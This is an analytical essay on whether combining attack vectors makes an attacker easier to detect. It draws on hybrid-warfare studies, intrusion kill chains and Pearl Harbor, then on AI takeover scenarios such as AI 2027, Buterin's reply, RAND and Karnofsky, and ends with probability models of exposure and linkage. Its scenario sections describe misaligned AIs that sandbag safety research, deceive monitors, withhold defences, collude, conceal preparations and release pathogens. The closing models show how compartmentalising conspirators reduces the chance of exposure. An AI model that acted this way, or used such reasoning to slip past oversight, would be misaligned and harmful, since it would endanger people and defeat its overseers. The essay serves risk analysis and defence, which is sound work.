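# Does combining attack vectors make an attacker easier to detect?

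## The two arguments and the terms they use

A *multi-vector campaign* is one actor's plan to do harm by two or more routes together. Each route is an *attack vector*, such as a pathogen, an intrusion into a computer network, or an effort to manipulate what people believe. Armies and governments mostly discuss such plans as hybrid warfare, which *Understanding Hybrid Warfare* (Cullen and Reichborn-Kjennerud, 2017) describes as the synchronised use of several instruments of power, fitted to the weak points of a particular society. Such plans also appear in scenarios of AI catastrophe and in the dispute over one such scenario, *AI 2027*.

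Combining attack vectors could plausibly make an attacker easier or harder to detect. The exposure argument is that more vectors require more preparation, and somebody may notice any piece of it. The overload argument is that simultaneous attacks on several fronts may overwhelm the people who have to respond, so that warnings go unread.

Suppose a small group wants to bring down the government of a coastal city. It plans to release a pathogen, disable the city's hospital computers, and flood residents with false messages telling them to keep away from doctors. For months beforehand, its members buy laboratory supplies, break into a hospital network, open fake accounts, and meet to agree on a date. Each of these steps taken before the attack is a *preparatory act*. The months before the first strike are the *preparation phase*, when the group needs secrecy. The *execution phase* begins with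 the first strike.

The group's *detection surface* is everything it must do, hold or leave behind that a defender could observe, such as the invoice, the freezer, the login record or a cousin's suspicions about the freezer. *Linkage* is the chance that discovering one part of the campaign exposes the others, as when a police officer who opens the freezer is led to the fake accounts. *Response capacity* is the number of warnings or incidents the defenders can investigate and act on in a given time, and *saturation* occurs when new ones arrive faster than that. *Lead time* is the interval between the first usable warning and the harm it warned of. A *false alarm* is a warning with no attack behind it, such as a report of a freezer that belongs to a caterer.

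Detection surface is easy to confuse with *attack surface*, a much older term. The glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, defines an attack surface as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. An attack surface belongs to the defender (the hospital's remote login page is part of one), while a detection surface, in the sense used here, belongs to the attacker. Either can change without the other. The hospital can close its login page without learning anything about the group, which could still become easier to find by recruiting a talkative fourth member, even if nothing in the city had changed. Forrester's *Introducing Detection Surface, The Cybersecurity Defense That Parallels Attack Surface* defines the newer term more narrowly, as the type of IT asset on which detection of attacker activity occurs, such as a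 Windows laptop or a cloud account. That definition works for a security team shopping for software, but it excludes sources of detection outside IT, such as the freezer and the cousin.

### The exposure argument

People in computer security like to say that an intruder has to find only one hole while the defender has to close them all. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, turned the saying round: the defender has to detect only one indicator of the intruder's presence to begin responding, and the chance of discovery grows as the intruder spreads to more systems. Bejtlich was writing about machines on a network. Stretch the point from more machines to more vectors and it becomes the exposure argument:

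1. Every attack vector needs preparatory acts of its own.
2. Coordinating the vectors needs further acts, such as meetings, messages and a shared timetable.
3. Some defender could see each of these acts.
4. So each added vector raises the chance that defenders discover the campaign before it starts.

In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) describe a related idea from their work at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. They divide an intrusion into seven stages, from research on the target to the final objective. They point out that the intruder has to complete every stage, so one successful countermeasure at any stage breaks the chain. They conclude, contrary to conventional wisdom, that persistent intruders have no inherent advantage over defenders.

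The step from premise 3 to the conclusion needs more support than it seems to, because an act that a defender *could* see may go unnoticed if nobody is looking. Bejtlich acknowledges that the necessary visibility is often outside the security team's control, because the team does not own the machines. Speed also matters. According to TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), a post on Bejtlich's blog, intruders generally cannot hide perfectly and for ever, but they become harder to detect the shorter they stay and the less they take. The post treats this as good news for the defence, presumably because an intruder who leaves quickly takes less. That does not help the defender if one short visit is enough to do the damage.

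A deeper objection is that premise 1 supports the conclusion only if the attacker adds each new vector at full size on top of the others. Cullen and Reichborn-Kjennerud think that capable attackers often spread the pressure over several instruments instead of pushing one harder. These attackers keep each instrument below the level at which the target would notice or respond, and still achieve at least as much coercion. The extra vectors then reduce what a defender can see on any one front. Cullen and Reichborn-Kjennerud's main example is Russia's treatment of Ukraine between 2013 and 2015, when Moscow used gas prices and loans alongside political and military pressure. They write that Ukraine knew the deals carried risks but did not grasp that Russia had designed them as a trap.

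The Ukraine example may not fully carry over to the group in the coastal city. In Ukraine, the aim was leverage over a government, and the gas contracts and loans were ordinary commerce that could be explained innocently at every stage. The group is worse placed because a half-prepared pathogen is no use to it, however many fake accounts it opens. When each vector has to reach some minimum before it has any effect, the attacker can't trade one off against another so freely, and premise 1 looks sound again.

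### The overload argument

The rival argument starts from the defenders and what they can get through in a day:

1. Defenders have a limited response capacity.
2. Simultaneous strikes through several vectors produce warnings and incidents faster than that capacity can handle them.
3. Under saturation, some warnings wait and others go unread.
4. So the added signals of a multi-vector campaign do not lead to action in time.

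Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. In *Countering Hybrid Warfare*, a handbook for governments, Monaghan, Cullen and Wegge (2019) assume that no government can respond to every hostile incident, and advise each to decide in advance which level of hostility it will tolerate and which it will counter. The worry about facing several threats at once is older. In a separate article with the same main title, Monaghan (2019) traces it to Western military theorists after the Gulf War of 1991, who feared opponents that would combine types of warfare "to overwhelm through complexity". Monaghan calls the cost and complexity of dealing with several types at once the true challenge of hybrid warfare, and expects planners to have to choose between forces that specialise in one threat and forces that can adapt to many. These are planners' judgements about what would be hard, offered without any count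 of incidents or measure of capacity.

Premise 2 is the doubtful one, because a target rarely has a single pool of response capacity. Different teams trace an outbreak in the city, repair hospital computers and rebut rumours, so three strikes may saturate none of them. The argument is stronger where the strikes burden the same people or equipment, as they do at the hospitals, which have to treat the sick without their records, at the mayor's office, where a handful of people must decide everything, and on the telephone lines. It is stronger still if one strike reduces the capacity needed to respond to another. Cullen and Reichborn-Kjennerud mention such an effect when they warn that a target may see a hybrid campaign only once the damage has begun to weaken its ability to defend itself.

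Simultaneity can also work against the attacker, as the same two authors point out. They write that a single disruption may look like a normal incident, but disruptions that repeat, or occur in several sectors at the same time, may together cross a threshold that each would have stayed under alone. For example, a hospital's IT department would ordinarily handle a computer failure, but a failure on the day that forty people arrive with the same strange fever is a reason to alert the national government.

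### From a signal to a response

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "detect", which people use for at least four different events: a signal exists, someone notices it, someone understands what it means, and someone acts on it in time.

Each can happen without the next. The record of the group's first intrusion may sit on a hospital server for a year without anyone reading it. Most such records go unread, and Forrester says bluntly that logging is not detection. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 is a famous case of noticing without understanding. The publisher's summary of *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962), the classic study of that failure, stresses that the United States had many warnings and that its intelligence services could read top-secret Japanese codes. But other reports pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, as History News Network's *Roberta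 Wohlstetter* recounts, and American planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. Wohlstetter called the mass of incomplete and conflicting reports "noise". Earlier signs of an attack had come to nothing, and these false alarms had made the country less alert. A false alarm takes time to check and also makes the next warning less believable.

A defender may also understand an attack without acting on it. *A warning system for hybrid threats*, from Hybrid CoE, a European centre in Helsinki that studies such campaigns, divides warning into four phases: directing the effort, collecting information, analysing the threats and communicating the analysis. An agency could carry out all four perfectly and the attack could still succeed, because none of them includes a response. Monaghan and colleagues likewise treat detection and response as separate components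 of a strategy, each with its own chapter and difficulties.

Distinguishing the four events shows that the two arguments conflict much less than they first seem to, since a multi-vector campaign could be both easier to notice and harder to stop. The premises of the exposure argument establish that more signals exist and make it more likely that someone notices one. Someone who accepts the overload argument can agree with this and still doubt that anyone will make sense of the signals and act on them in time.

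The arguments also mostly apply to different phases of an attack. Exposure is mainly a danger during preparation, when the attacker still has something to hide and discovery can prevent the attack altogether. Overload occurs mainly during execution, when secrecy matters less and the defenders are short of time and people. Both arguments can therefore be true of the same campaign. Because it chose three vectors, the group in the city may run a higher risk of arrest in the spring and do more harm in the summer, if it gets that far. Whether the choice benefits the group depends on how large each effect is, which can't be determined by reasoning from premises alone.

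The division by phases is approximate, and it suits a sudden catastrophe better than slow coercion. Overload can occur in the preparation phase, when analysts who already have too many false alarms miss an invoice months before any attack. Some campaigns barely have phases. Cullen and Reichborn-Kjennerud argue that hybrid attackers raise the pressure on one front while easing it on another, taking advantage of effects as they appear, with no single day on which the attack begins.

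### Three questions for the evidence

Within a single vector, discovering one part of an attack can expose the rest. Hutchins and colleagues describe campaign analysis, in which defenders compare intrusions over time and link them by whatever the intruder reuses. In their own case from March 2009, defenders connected three attempts within three weeks and stopped the third, although it looked quite different from the first two and relied on a software flaw the defenders hadn't known about. The intruder had changed the sender, the recipients and the bait, but defenders could still link the attempts because they shared the same hidden program and some of the same network addresses. This is good evidence for linkage, but under favourable conditions, with one defender, one sort of data and one intruder with habits. By contrast, a laboratory invoice and a login record, which come from different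 vectors, have no field in common that a computer could match. They are connected through people, by a shared payment or a conversation, and the agencies that hold the two records may never share information.

Monaghan and colleagues therefore argue that detecting synchronised attacks through several vectors requires coordinated information sharing. They describe a Finnish experiment in which a few analysts in the prime minister's office collect reports from ministries and private bodies of anything unusual, however trivial it seems, but they give no record of what this has detected. Cullen (2018), in *Hybrid threats as a new 'wicked problem' for early warning*, gives two reasons to expect such work to be hard. Each campaign may have its own signature, which would make the last one a poor guide to the next, and political and economic indicators tend to be consistent with many possible futures,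 only some of them threatening.

How much linkage matters depends on whether the attacker needs every part to work or only one. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) offers a notation for this distinction. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at its root and the ways of reaching it as branches. Some branches are alternatives, called OR nodes. For example, a burglar can open a safe by picking the lock *or* by cutting through the door. Others are AND nodes, where the attacker must achieve everything listed. To overhear the combination, the burglar must listen in on the owner *and* get the owner to say it aloud. If a multi-vector campaign is an AND node, defenders can stop the whole campaign by stopping any part, so every added vector is one more way to fail. If it is an OR node, each vector is a backup for the others. The chain that Hutchins and colleagues describe is an AND structure inside one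 vector, and it reveals little about how the vectors relate to one another. A campaign may well consist of three such chains, each easily broken, of which the attacker needs only one to succeed. The city group's plan falls somewhere between the two types, because the pathogen would do harm alone and the other two parts would make the harm worse. Police who find the fake accounts have spoiled the plan but haven't prevented the outbreak, unless the accounts lead them to the freezer.

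The lead time may be too short to act on. Cullen thinks defenders are much less likely to understand a hybrid threat, or even see it, before its effects are under way, which would make the lead time roughly zero. Even when it is longer, defenders use it up while they are unsure whether to act. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Pate-Cornell, 2015) describes an analyst who has seen some signals of a coming attack and must choose between alerting a superior now and waiting to learn more. An early alert is more likely to be a false alarm, and Pearl Harbor showed that false alarms can do harm. Waiting gives the analyst better information but leaves less time to use it. A detective who finds the freezer a month before the chosen date has time to watch it and follow its owner to the others, but one who finds it the night before can only seize it and hope that it was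 the only part that mattered.

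## Scenario analyses of AI catastrophe

In some scenarios of AI catastrophe, the lead time is close to zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, describes a system that appears to serve human interests until it has enough power, then releases engineered pathogens in large cities while its cyberattacks cripple communications. The survey suggests that an entrenched AI could coordinate all this more easily than human plotters could. That weakens the exposure argument's second premise, that coordination takes meetings, messages and a shared timetable. Copies of one program may need very little of this, and they have no relatives who might expose the plot.

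The best-known scenario is stranger. The warning comes nearly three years before the attack, and the people who receive it decide to carry on.

### The warning in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a mostly month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems take over AI research. It has two endings, and in the "race" ending everyone dies.

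In September 2027, Agent-4 does AI research better than any human, but it is misaligned, meaning that training has left it with goals other than the ones OpenBrain intended. An older system, Agent-3, monitors it and finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them *better* at some safety research, as if they had been doing it badly on purpose. Probes that read Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. Either finding alone could be a quirk, but together they worry the safety researchers enough to write a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times* in October. Although the warning signs have been noticed and understood, a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is two months behind.

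Quick fixes then make the warning signs disappear but leave the problem in place. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. The safety team keeps writing urgent memos, which the company ignores as it did the earlier ones. This resembles saturation, except that OpenBrain has time to read the memos and is unwilling to. People outside the company discount the new warnings because they remember earlier ones, about AI-enabled bioweapons and stock market crashes, that did not come true. Wohlstetter thought false alarms had similarly dulled American vigilance before Pearl Harbor.

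In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 might be able to stage a coup in December 2027, but humans could still shut it down, so it sticks to office politics and lobbying and breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure of getting away with it. In mid-2030, Consensus-1, a joint successor to the American and Chinese AIs, releases a dozen quiet-spreading pathogens in major cities and later triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors. The lead time from the memo to the release of the pathogens is nearly three years. But *AI 2027* also describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control, which would make the lead time about three months.

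Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe a multi-vector campaign in which the vectors come one after another. Persuasion begins years before the pathogens and removes the defenders' wish to respond, so in 2030 there is no active defense to overload. The persuasion is deliberately modest: the scenario depicts ordinary lobbying done extremely well, without claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. The most important preparatory act is therefore giving good but slightly slanted advice, and it's hard to see what a monitor would look for.

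A campaign with more closely linked attacks would leave more evidence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an AI could use hacking to get blackmail material or money, then use these to influence people. That makes each vector easier to carry out, but a blackmailed official knows about the blackmail, and anyone who investigates the threat has a reason to ask where the material came from.

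### Whether defences would survive a combined attack

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts most of the AI 2027 scenario for the sake of argument but disputes its ending. He thinks the scenario gives its leading AI godlike powers while leaving everyone else's defences roughly where they were, even though in the same story medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He asks what would happen in biology, hacking and persuasion if the defenders had the new technology too.

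Buterin would combine several measures against a pathogen. Better indoor air might cut transmission fourfold. Telling people within hours that they are infected, so that they stay at home, might cut it threefold, and crudely boosting the airways' immune defences might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplying these gives an 18-fold reduction in the number of people each patient infects, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. The three figures are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works as well in combination as it would alone and that nearly everybody adopts all of them.

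Buterin also argues that with enough continuous genetic sequencing of whatever is in the environment, a quiet pathogen would be very unlikely to reach the whole world without setting off alarms. He says the same of several pathogens and chemicals that become dangerous only in combination. Sequencing can find a new virus, whereas PCR, the standard laboratory test, cannot because it copies genetic sequences that are already known.

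If this is right, dividing an attack into innocent-looking parts does not hide it, because a monitor that flags anything unfamiliar can detect the parts even when their purpose is unclear. Detection may not help the defenders much, though, because somebody would still have to decide that a newly detected virus was an emergency. The pathogens in *AI 2027* spread silently until the spray arrives, so the sequencers would detect a new virus without an outbreak of disease, presumably alongside many new viruses that really are harmless.

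Buterin says he is more optimistic about hacking than most experts. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would find plenty of bugs, but if software developers have similar tools, they can find the bugs first. He expects that the code guarding anything vital will eventually have no exploitable flaws. He adds that if a hundred million superintelligent copies can't produce such code, superintelligence is much less powerful than the scenario supposes. To counter persuasion, he proposes a more fragmented supply of information and personal AI systems that check what their owners read. Universal adoption would be very difficult in the time available, but it might be enough to equip the people who make the main decisions, such as politicians, civil servants and some programmers.

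Buterin examines hacking and persuasion because an attacker could combine them with a pathogen. The defences against disease work only if three conditions hold:

1. Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and the leading AI does not control them all.
2. The leading AI cannot hack the defences of every other country or city and disable them immediately.
3. The leading AI does not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves.

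Since the defenders need all three conditions, the attacker has to break only one. In an attack tree, this is an AND node with an OR node beneath it. The pathogen has to work, and at least one of captured security forces, hacking or persuasion has to clear its path. Any one of those three is enough, so exposing the hacking would not save anyone if the persuasion had already succeeded. Exposing the pathogen in time might save people, because the attack cannot work without it.

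The second condition also affects the attacker's risk of exposure, though Buterin does not make this point. If cities run different systems, an AI that can break into only half of them on the first day warns the other half. The attacker must therefore keep its intrusions hidden until all of them are ready, and diversity among the defenders makes that wait longer.

Buterin writes that a full biological war against an AI would still be extremely dangerous, but that a high probability of even partial failure would strongly deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. The incentive is plausible, and a version of it appears in *AI 2027*, where Consensus-1 delays its betrayal because it wants to be sure of success. But Consensus-1 uses the extra time to consolidate its power. This kind of deterrence gives the defenders years, but that time helps them little unless someone the AI has not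 won over is still watching it.

### Missing defences as evidence

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay with comments and mainly asked who would build all these sensors and filters. He agrees that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could foil any particular plan, but he doesn't expect such a rival to exist. He imagines that in 2028 the leading companies absorb, partner with or squash their competitors, so almost all new technology comes from misaligned AIs, which would sabotage anything that threatened their long-term plans. He thinks a trustworthy AI six months behind would probably lose. Abram Demski makes the same objection in a reply and doubts that more companies would help much, since they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

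For detection this is about the worst possible case. The device meant to catch the pathogen would come from the party releasing it.

Tom Davidson replied that an AI may not be able to withhold defences without "tipping its hand". Suppose OpenBrain's staff ask their AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for fifty. If the experts come up with a great idea that the AI missed, that is some evidence of misalignment, and the company can train against it. An ordinary plotter can't be detected this way. People expect inventions from a system they built to invent things, but they don't expect the group in the coastal city to invent an air filter, so its failure to do so raises no suspicion.

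Kokotajlo thought the AI could fund impressive defensive projects, leave out the ones that would stop it, and get away with it. He compared this to OpenAI, which he said would be pioneering better corporate governance if it really cared about preventing concentrations of power. Hardly anyone treats its failure to do so as proof of bad intent, because there is no consensus on what the company obviously ought to be doing. Lukas Finnveden objected that OpenAI would respond if the US government and most of civil society pressed it, and that OpenBrain's staff have that sort of leverage over their own AI. Kokotajlo conceded the point for a company that is united and suspicious, but he was picturing one where the leaders trust the AI and a few junior employees are worried. Davidson agreed that OpenBrain was unlikely to go to so much trouble.

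So they disagree less about whether the evidence would exist than about whether anyone would treat it as evidence. Also, Davidson's test can catch only the omission of ideas that humans could have had.

The test would miss an AI that produces a poor version of the defence, a possibility Demski mentions in passing. Physical products offer some protection against this, since a laboratory can measure whether an air filter works without trusting its designer.

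An AI that holds back a defence also needs any other AIs that could notice to stay silent. Finnveden expects misaligned superintelligences to collude against humanity and share the gains. Davidson asked why none of them would side with humans instead, since a single defector could inform on all the others. Finnveden answered that humans were unlikely to offer a large enough reward, and that once AIs were capable enough, people could no longer judge which of their accusations were true. Davidson thought some evidence would be obvious to anyone, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of its company's computers. He also suggested that an AI afraid of informers would have to limit itself to plans too complicated for another AI to report convincingly. This restriction would hinder the plot, and more so as the number of AIs involved grew.

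Much of this depends on how concentrated power is. Kokotajlo says he would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the frontier, provided that at least one had a trustworthy AI. He also concedes that real events would probably be messier than the story, more like a war than a single strike. Viliam, another commenter, expects an AI to deal with well-prepared humans by attacking in several ways at once, after years of making preparedness unfashionable. The extra vectors in that version would reach people the virus misses, but the AI would also have more to prepare while at least some people were watching.

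### How much an AI would have to hide

Three researchers at RAND, an American research institute, examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by considering nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

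In Vermeer's analysis, nuclear war would not cause human extinction, even with all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Vermeer thinks a combination of pathogens could probably come close to total lethality, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They would do so because they had noticed the pandemic, so even very late detection helps when the attacker needs to kill everyone. The most potent greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, but the AI would have to produce a few hundred megatons of them without international monitors stopping it.

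The team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities, and would fail without any one of them:

- It must have extinction as an objective.
- It must control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launches or chemical plants.
- It must be able to persuade humans to help, and to hide its actions long enough to succeed.
- It must be able to keep going without humans to maintain it.

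The two halves of the third capability conflict. Every human helper is a possible witness, and an AI that needs chemical plants, drivers and landlords needs many helpers. It can deceive them about the purpose of the work, but it then has to maintain each deception to avoid detection.

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* treats the threats separately in its scenarios, but acknowledges that a capable adversary "might choose to employ multiple methods together", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. In the report's example, a pathogen need not be more than 99 per cent lethal, because nuclear weapons would then strike any surviving centres of population. Combining vectors lowers the standard that each has to meet, as Cullen and Reichborn-Kjennerud observed of states that spread pressure over several instruments. But the AI in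 this example can use a less deadly pathogen only if it also gains access to a nuclear arsenal, which would be hard to do unnoticed. The example shows that a combination could be more lethal, but not whether it would be easier to hide.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that RAND's analysis uses the wrong threshold, because those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. When German bombers destroyed much of Rotterdam in 1940, they killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the country surrendered. An AI that gained control by such means could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. The Observatory adds that manipulation might remove the will to resist altogether, and that an AI could hack banks and hire the people it needed.

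One commenter answered that the Observatory was moving the goalposts, since RAND had chosen a narrow question on purpose. That seems a fair defence of the study, and RAND addressed loss of control separately in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). But the Observatory's objection matters a great deal for detection. An AI that wants control has to keep its secret only until it has control, and may need far smaller preparations than one that has to reach every island. The Rotterdam ratio exaggerates how small those preparations could be, because it counts the dead and leaves out the German army, which had invaded four days earlier. Nobody could have assembled that army in secret with the resources needed to kill 1,150 people. Coercion also has to become open at some point, because victims have to know they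 are under attack before they can surrender.

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, describes how preparation could go unnoticed even if AI systems were only about as capable as skilled humans. Whoever trains the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. If these copies wanted to overthrow humanity, he argues, they would mostly behave themselves while their numbers and responsibilities grew, like a population that doesn't revolt until it sees a real chance of success. They would need a safe place to operate, which he calls an "AI headquarters". Human allies could rent the servers and buy the land, and because humans would officially own the property, the authorities could find the danger very hard to detect. Even people who knew about a headquarters might not realize the scale of its purpose.

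Karnofsky guesses there would be some warning signs. He doubts they would allow a timely response, since civil wars and revolutions also have warning signs and people still go from peace to fighting very quickly. The preparatory acts he lists are mostly commercial, like the gas contracts in Ukraine, so they give an investigator little evidence.

Karnofsky's argument assumes that the AIs cooperate with one another against humans, and he postpones the question of why they would. With hundreds of millions of copies, the argument depends heavily on that assumption. Copies of the same system share whatever produced the plot, so one copy that misbehaves openly is evidence about all the rest, which is about as much linkage as a defender could hope for. (How much linkage changes the odds is a question for the mathematical models.) Karnofsky expects scattered incidents of this sort but supposes that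 the world would go on using AI anyway.

If combining attack vectors makes an attacker easier to detect, the useful warnings come early and do not resemble an attack. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) describes an AI takeover scenario that includes a series of increasingly fatal pandemics. It places the best moment to intervene before any of these events, when AI has not yet begun to accelerate its own development. A government that followed this advice would be monitoring AI laboratories before there was any pathogen to find.

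### What a scenario can establish

*AI 2027*, which describes itself as one of many possible futures, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It argues that writing out the whole picture reveals questions and connections that vaguer claims leave hidden, which makes the exercise a useful test of coherence. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version, from the branching point to about 2035, and predicted that he would get stuck on who builds the trustworthy AI advisers and when. A defence is flawed if it has to be in place before anyone who could build it is there to do so, and an essay can overlook that problem more easily than a dated story can.

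RAND's method is lopsided in a different way. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis that no such scenario exists, but three unconvincing ones cannot confirm it, because a fourth might work. Demski relies on this when he says that a superintelligence would probably find a better mechanism than any we can think of. He may well be right, but his reply works equally well against every defence, so it doesn't show whether a plan with three vectors is easier to discover than a plan with one.

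None of these works shows how often such an attacker would be detected. Each added detail makes a story easier to examine but less likely to come true exactly as written, and the writers choose whether the monitors notice. Kokotajlo and his co-authors based the race ending of *AI 2027*, with its 6–4 vote, on what seemed most plausible to them, and later added a "slowdown" ending that starts from the same warning and the same committee. Counting scenarios would not help, since a hundred in which the AI escapes notice might only show what writers find plausible. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, and it is no easier to calculate the odds of detecting the AI first.

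The speed of AI progress is one quantity in these stories that would matter if someone could measure it. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the team that produced *AI 2027*, explains that 2027 was the team's single most likely year for superhuman AI, but never its median forecast. It holds that events depend more on how fast AI improves after it takes off than on the year it takes off. *AI 2027* says that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than depicted. The three months between the leaked memo and the loss of control would become fifteen months at the slow end and less than three weeks at the fast end, in which case the committee might not have met.

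## Models of exposure: how added steps change the chance of discovery

Scenarios cannot give the odds of catching a plotter, but elementary probability can show what the odds depend on. Suppose an attacker has to carry out n preparatory acts, and each has the same chance p of coming to some defender's notice. Suppose also that the acts are independent, so that noticing one makes it no more or less likely that anyone notices another. The attacker gets past the first act with probability 1 − p, past the first two with probability (1 − p)², and past all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case somebody notices at least one act, so

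chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose, for illustration, that p, the chance of any one act being noticed, is 5 per cent and that each attack vector takes 8 acts. An attacker using one vector then has a 34 per cent chance of discovery (1 − 0.95^8). Using three such vectors takes 24 acts and raises the chance to 71 per cent. Adding 4 coordinating acts, such as meetings to agree on a date, raises it to 76 per cent.

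These figures apply to an attacker who prepares every vector at full size. An attacker who spreads the effort across vectors, as Cullen and Reichborn-Kjennerud expect, would have to use each one very lightly to avoid the extra risk. If lighter use of three vectors reduced p from 5 per cent to about 1.7 per cent, 24 acts would carry the same 34 per cent risk as 8 acts at the original p.

The formula's result also depends on what "notice" means. If defenders understand and act on only half of what they see, the effective p is 2.5 per cent, and the chance of discovery for an attacker using three vectors falls from 71 to 46 per cent.

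Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, applies the same reasoning to people instead of acts, to estimate whether a conspiracy such as a faked moon landing could have stayed secret. In this model, each conspirator has a small yearly chance of leaking, and a single leak exposes everything. Grimes estimates that chance from three scandals that were exposed. The surveillance programme PRISM, with at most 30,000 people involved over six years, gives about 4 in a million per person per year. A scandal over FBI forensic evidence, with 500 people over six years, gives a chance sixty times higher. Both estimates are deliberately low. For PRISM, the 30,000 figure was the entire staff of the National Security Agency, most of whom presumably knew nothing about the programme.

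Grimes concludes that conspiracies of a thousand people or more quickly become untenable. That holds at the higher rate, which gives a thousand people even odds of exposure within about three years, but at the lower rate reaching even odds would take about 170 years. For ten people plotting for one year, even the higher rate gives a risk of only about 1 in 400. Employees of large institutions are a poor guide to how members of a murderous cell would behave, but if the rate is anywhere near right, a small group is more likely to be exposed by outsiders who notice something than by its own members, a risk Grimes leaves out.

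The risk of discovery also grows with time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* presents a later version of the model, which adds up the conspirators' risk of leaking over the life of the secret. This matters for a multi-vector campaign because all the vectors have to be ready on the same day, so the two that are finished first can be discovered while the attacker completes the slowest.

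### What the attacker needs

If we ignore the 4 coordinating acts, an attacker who needs all three vectors to go unnoticed succeeds 29 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for an attacker who needs and prepares only one. The exposure argument is therefore correct for plans that need every vector, which are AND nodes in Schneier's notation.

Now suppose the attacker needs only one of the three vectors to succeed. Defenders catch a given vector 34 per cent of the time. If discovering a vector stops only that vector, they stop all three just 4 per cent of the time (0.337³), and at least one gets through the other 96 per cent. The acts and the watchers are the same as before, so defenders still discover at least part of the campaign 71 per cent of the time.

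What separates the two results is linkage. Let q be the chance that any discovery stops the whole campaign, which requires the defenders both to trace the other parts and to act on them. There are three cases:

- In 29.2 per cent of campaigns nobody notices anything, and linkage has nothing to work on.
- In 3.8 per cent defenders find all three vectors separately, and linkage isn't needed.
- In the remaining 67.0 per cent they find one or two vectors and miss the rest. The campaign survives with probability 1 − q.

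The chance that something gets through is therefore 0.292 + 0.670(1 − q).

| Linkage (q) | Chance that at least one of three vectors gets through | Compared with one vector alone (66%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | much better for the attacker |
| 25% | 79% | better |
| 45% | 66% | about equal |
| 50% | 63% | slightly worse |
| 75% | 46% | worse |
| 100% | 29% | much worse |

Above a linkage of about 45 per cent, combining leaves the attacker worse off than using a single vector.

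This explains much of the dispute. People who picture one arrest unravelling the entire plot are assuming that q is near 100 per cent, which would make every added vector a liability, while those who picture sealed cells and backup plans are assuming that q is near zero. They could agree on the number of acts, how visible each act is and the 71 per cent, and still reach opposite conclusions. Showing that complicated plots attract more attention would not settle the dispute, because both sides can accept it.

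The threshold of 45 per cent varies with the number of vectors and, when there are three, with p. With two equally visible vectors it is 50 per cent, whatever the value of p. With three it is (2 − s)/3, where s is the chance that one vector escapes notice by itself. If p is 1 per cent, the threshold is about 36 per cent, and if p is 20 per cent, it is about 61 per cent. The more closely defenders watch each act, the more linkage they need before combining becomes a mistake for the attacker, because spare vectors are most useful to an attacker who will probably lose any given one.

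Including the coordinating acts again makes a much larger difference. They belong to all three vectors. If a defender who notices one of them can therefore stop the whole attack, four such acts lower the threshold from 45 per cent to 22. They added only five points to the chance of discovery in the first formula, but the police can do much more damage to the plot by finding a meeting of all the plotters than by finding an invoice.

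The threshold also falls, to about 37 per cent, if each vector the defenders find gives them another chance to expose the rest. In the simple version, they get only one chance, no matter how many vectors they find.

The calculations so far count any surviving vector as a success, but the group in the coastal city mostly needs the pathogen to go undetected, and adding the other two vectors can only make that less likely. At a linkage of 45 per cent, the chance falls from 66 per cent to about 50 per cent. The hospital intrusion and the false messages would have to make the outbreak at least a third more harmful to be worth the added risk.

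### Where linkage comes from

A plotter can lower q by keeping people apart. Suppose three teams each know one coordinator and nobody else. To expose the whole campaign after catching one team, police have to trace the coordinator and then each of the other two teams. If they have a 50 per cent chance of success at each of those three steps, they expose the whole campaign only 12.5 per cent of the time. To reach the 45 per cent threshold, they would need about a 77 per cent chance at each step.

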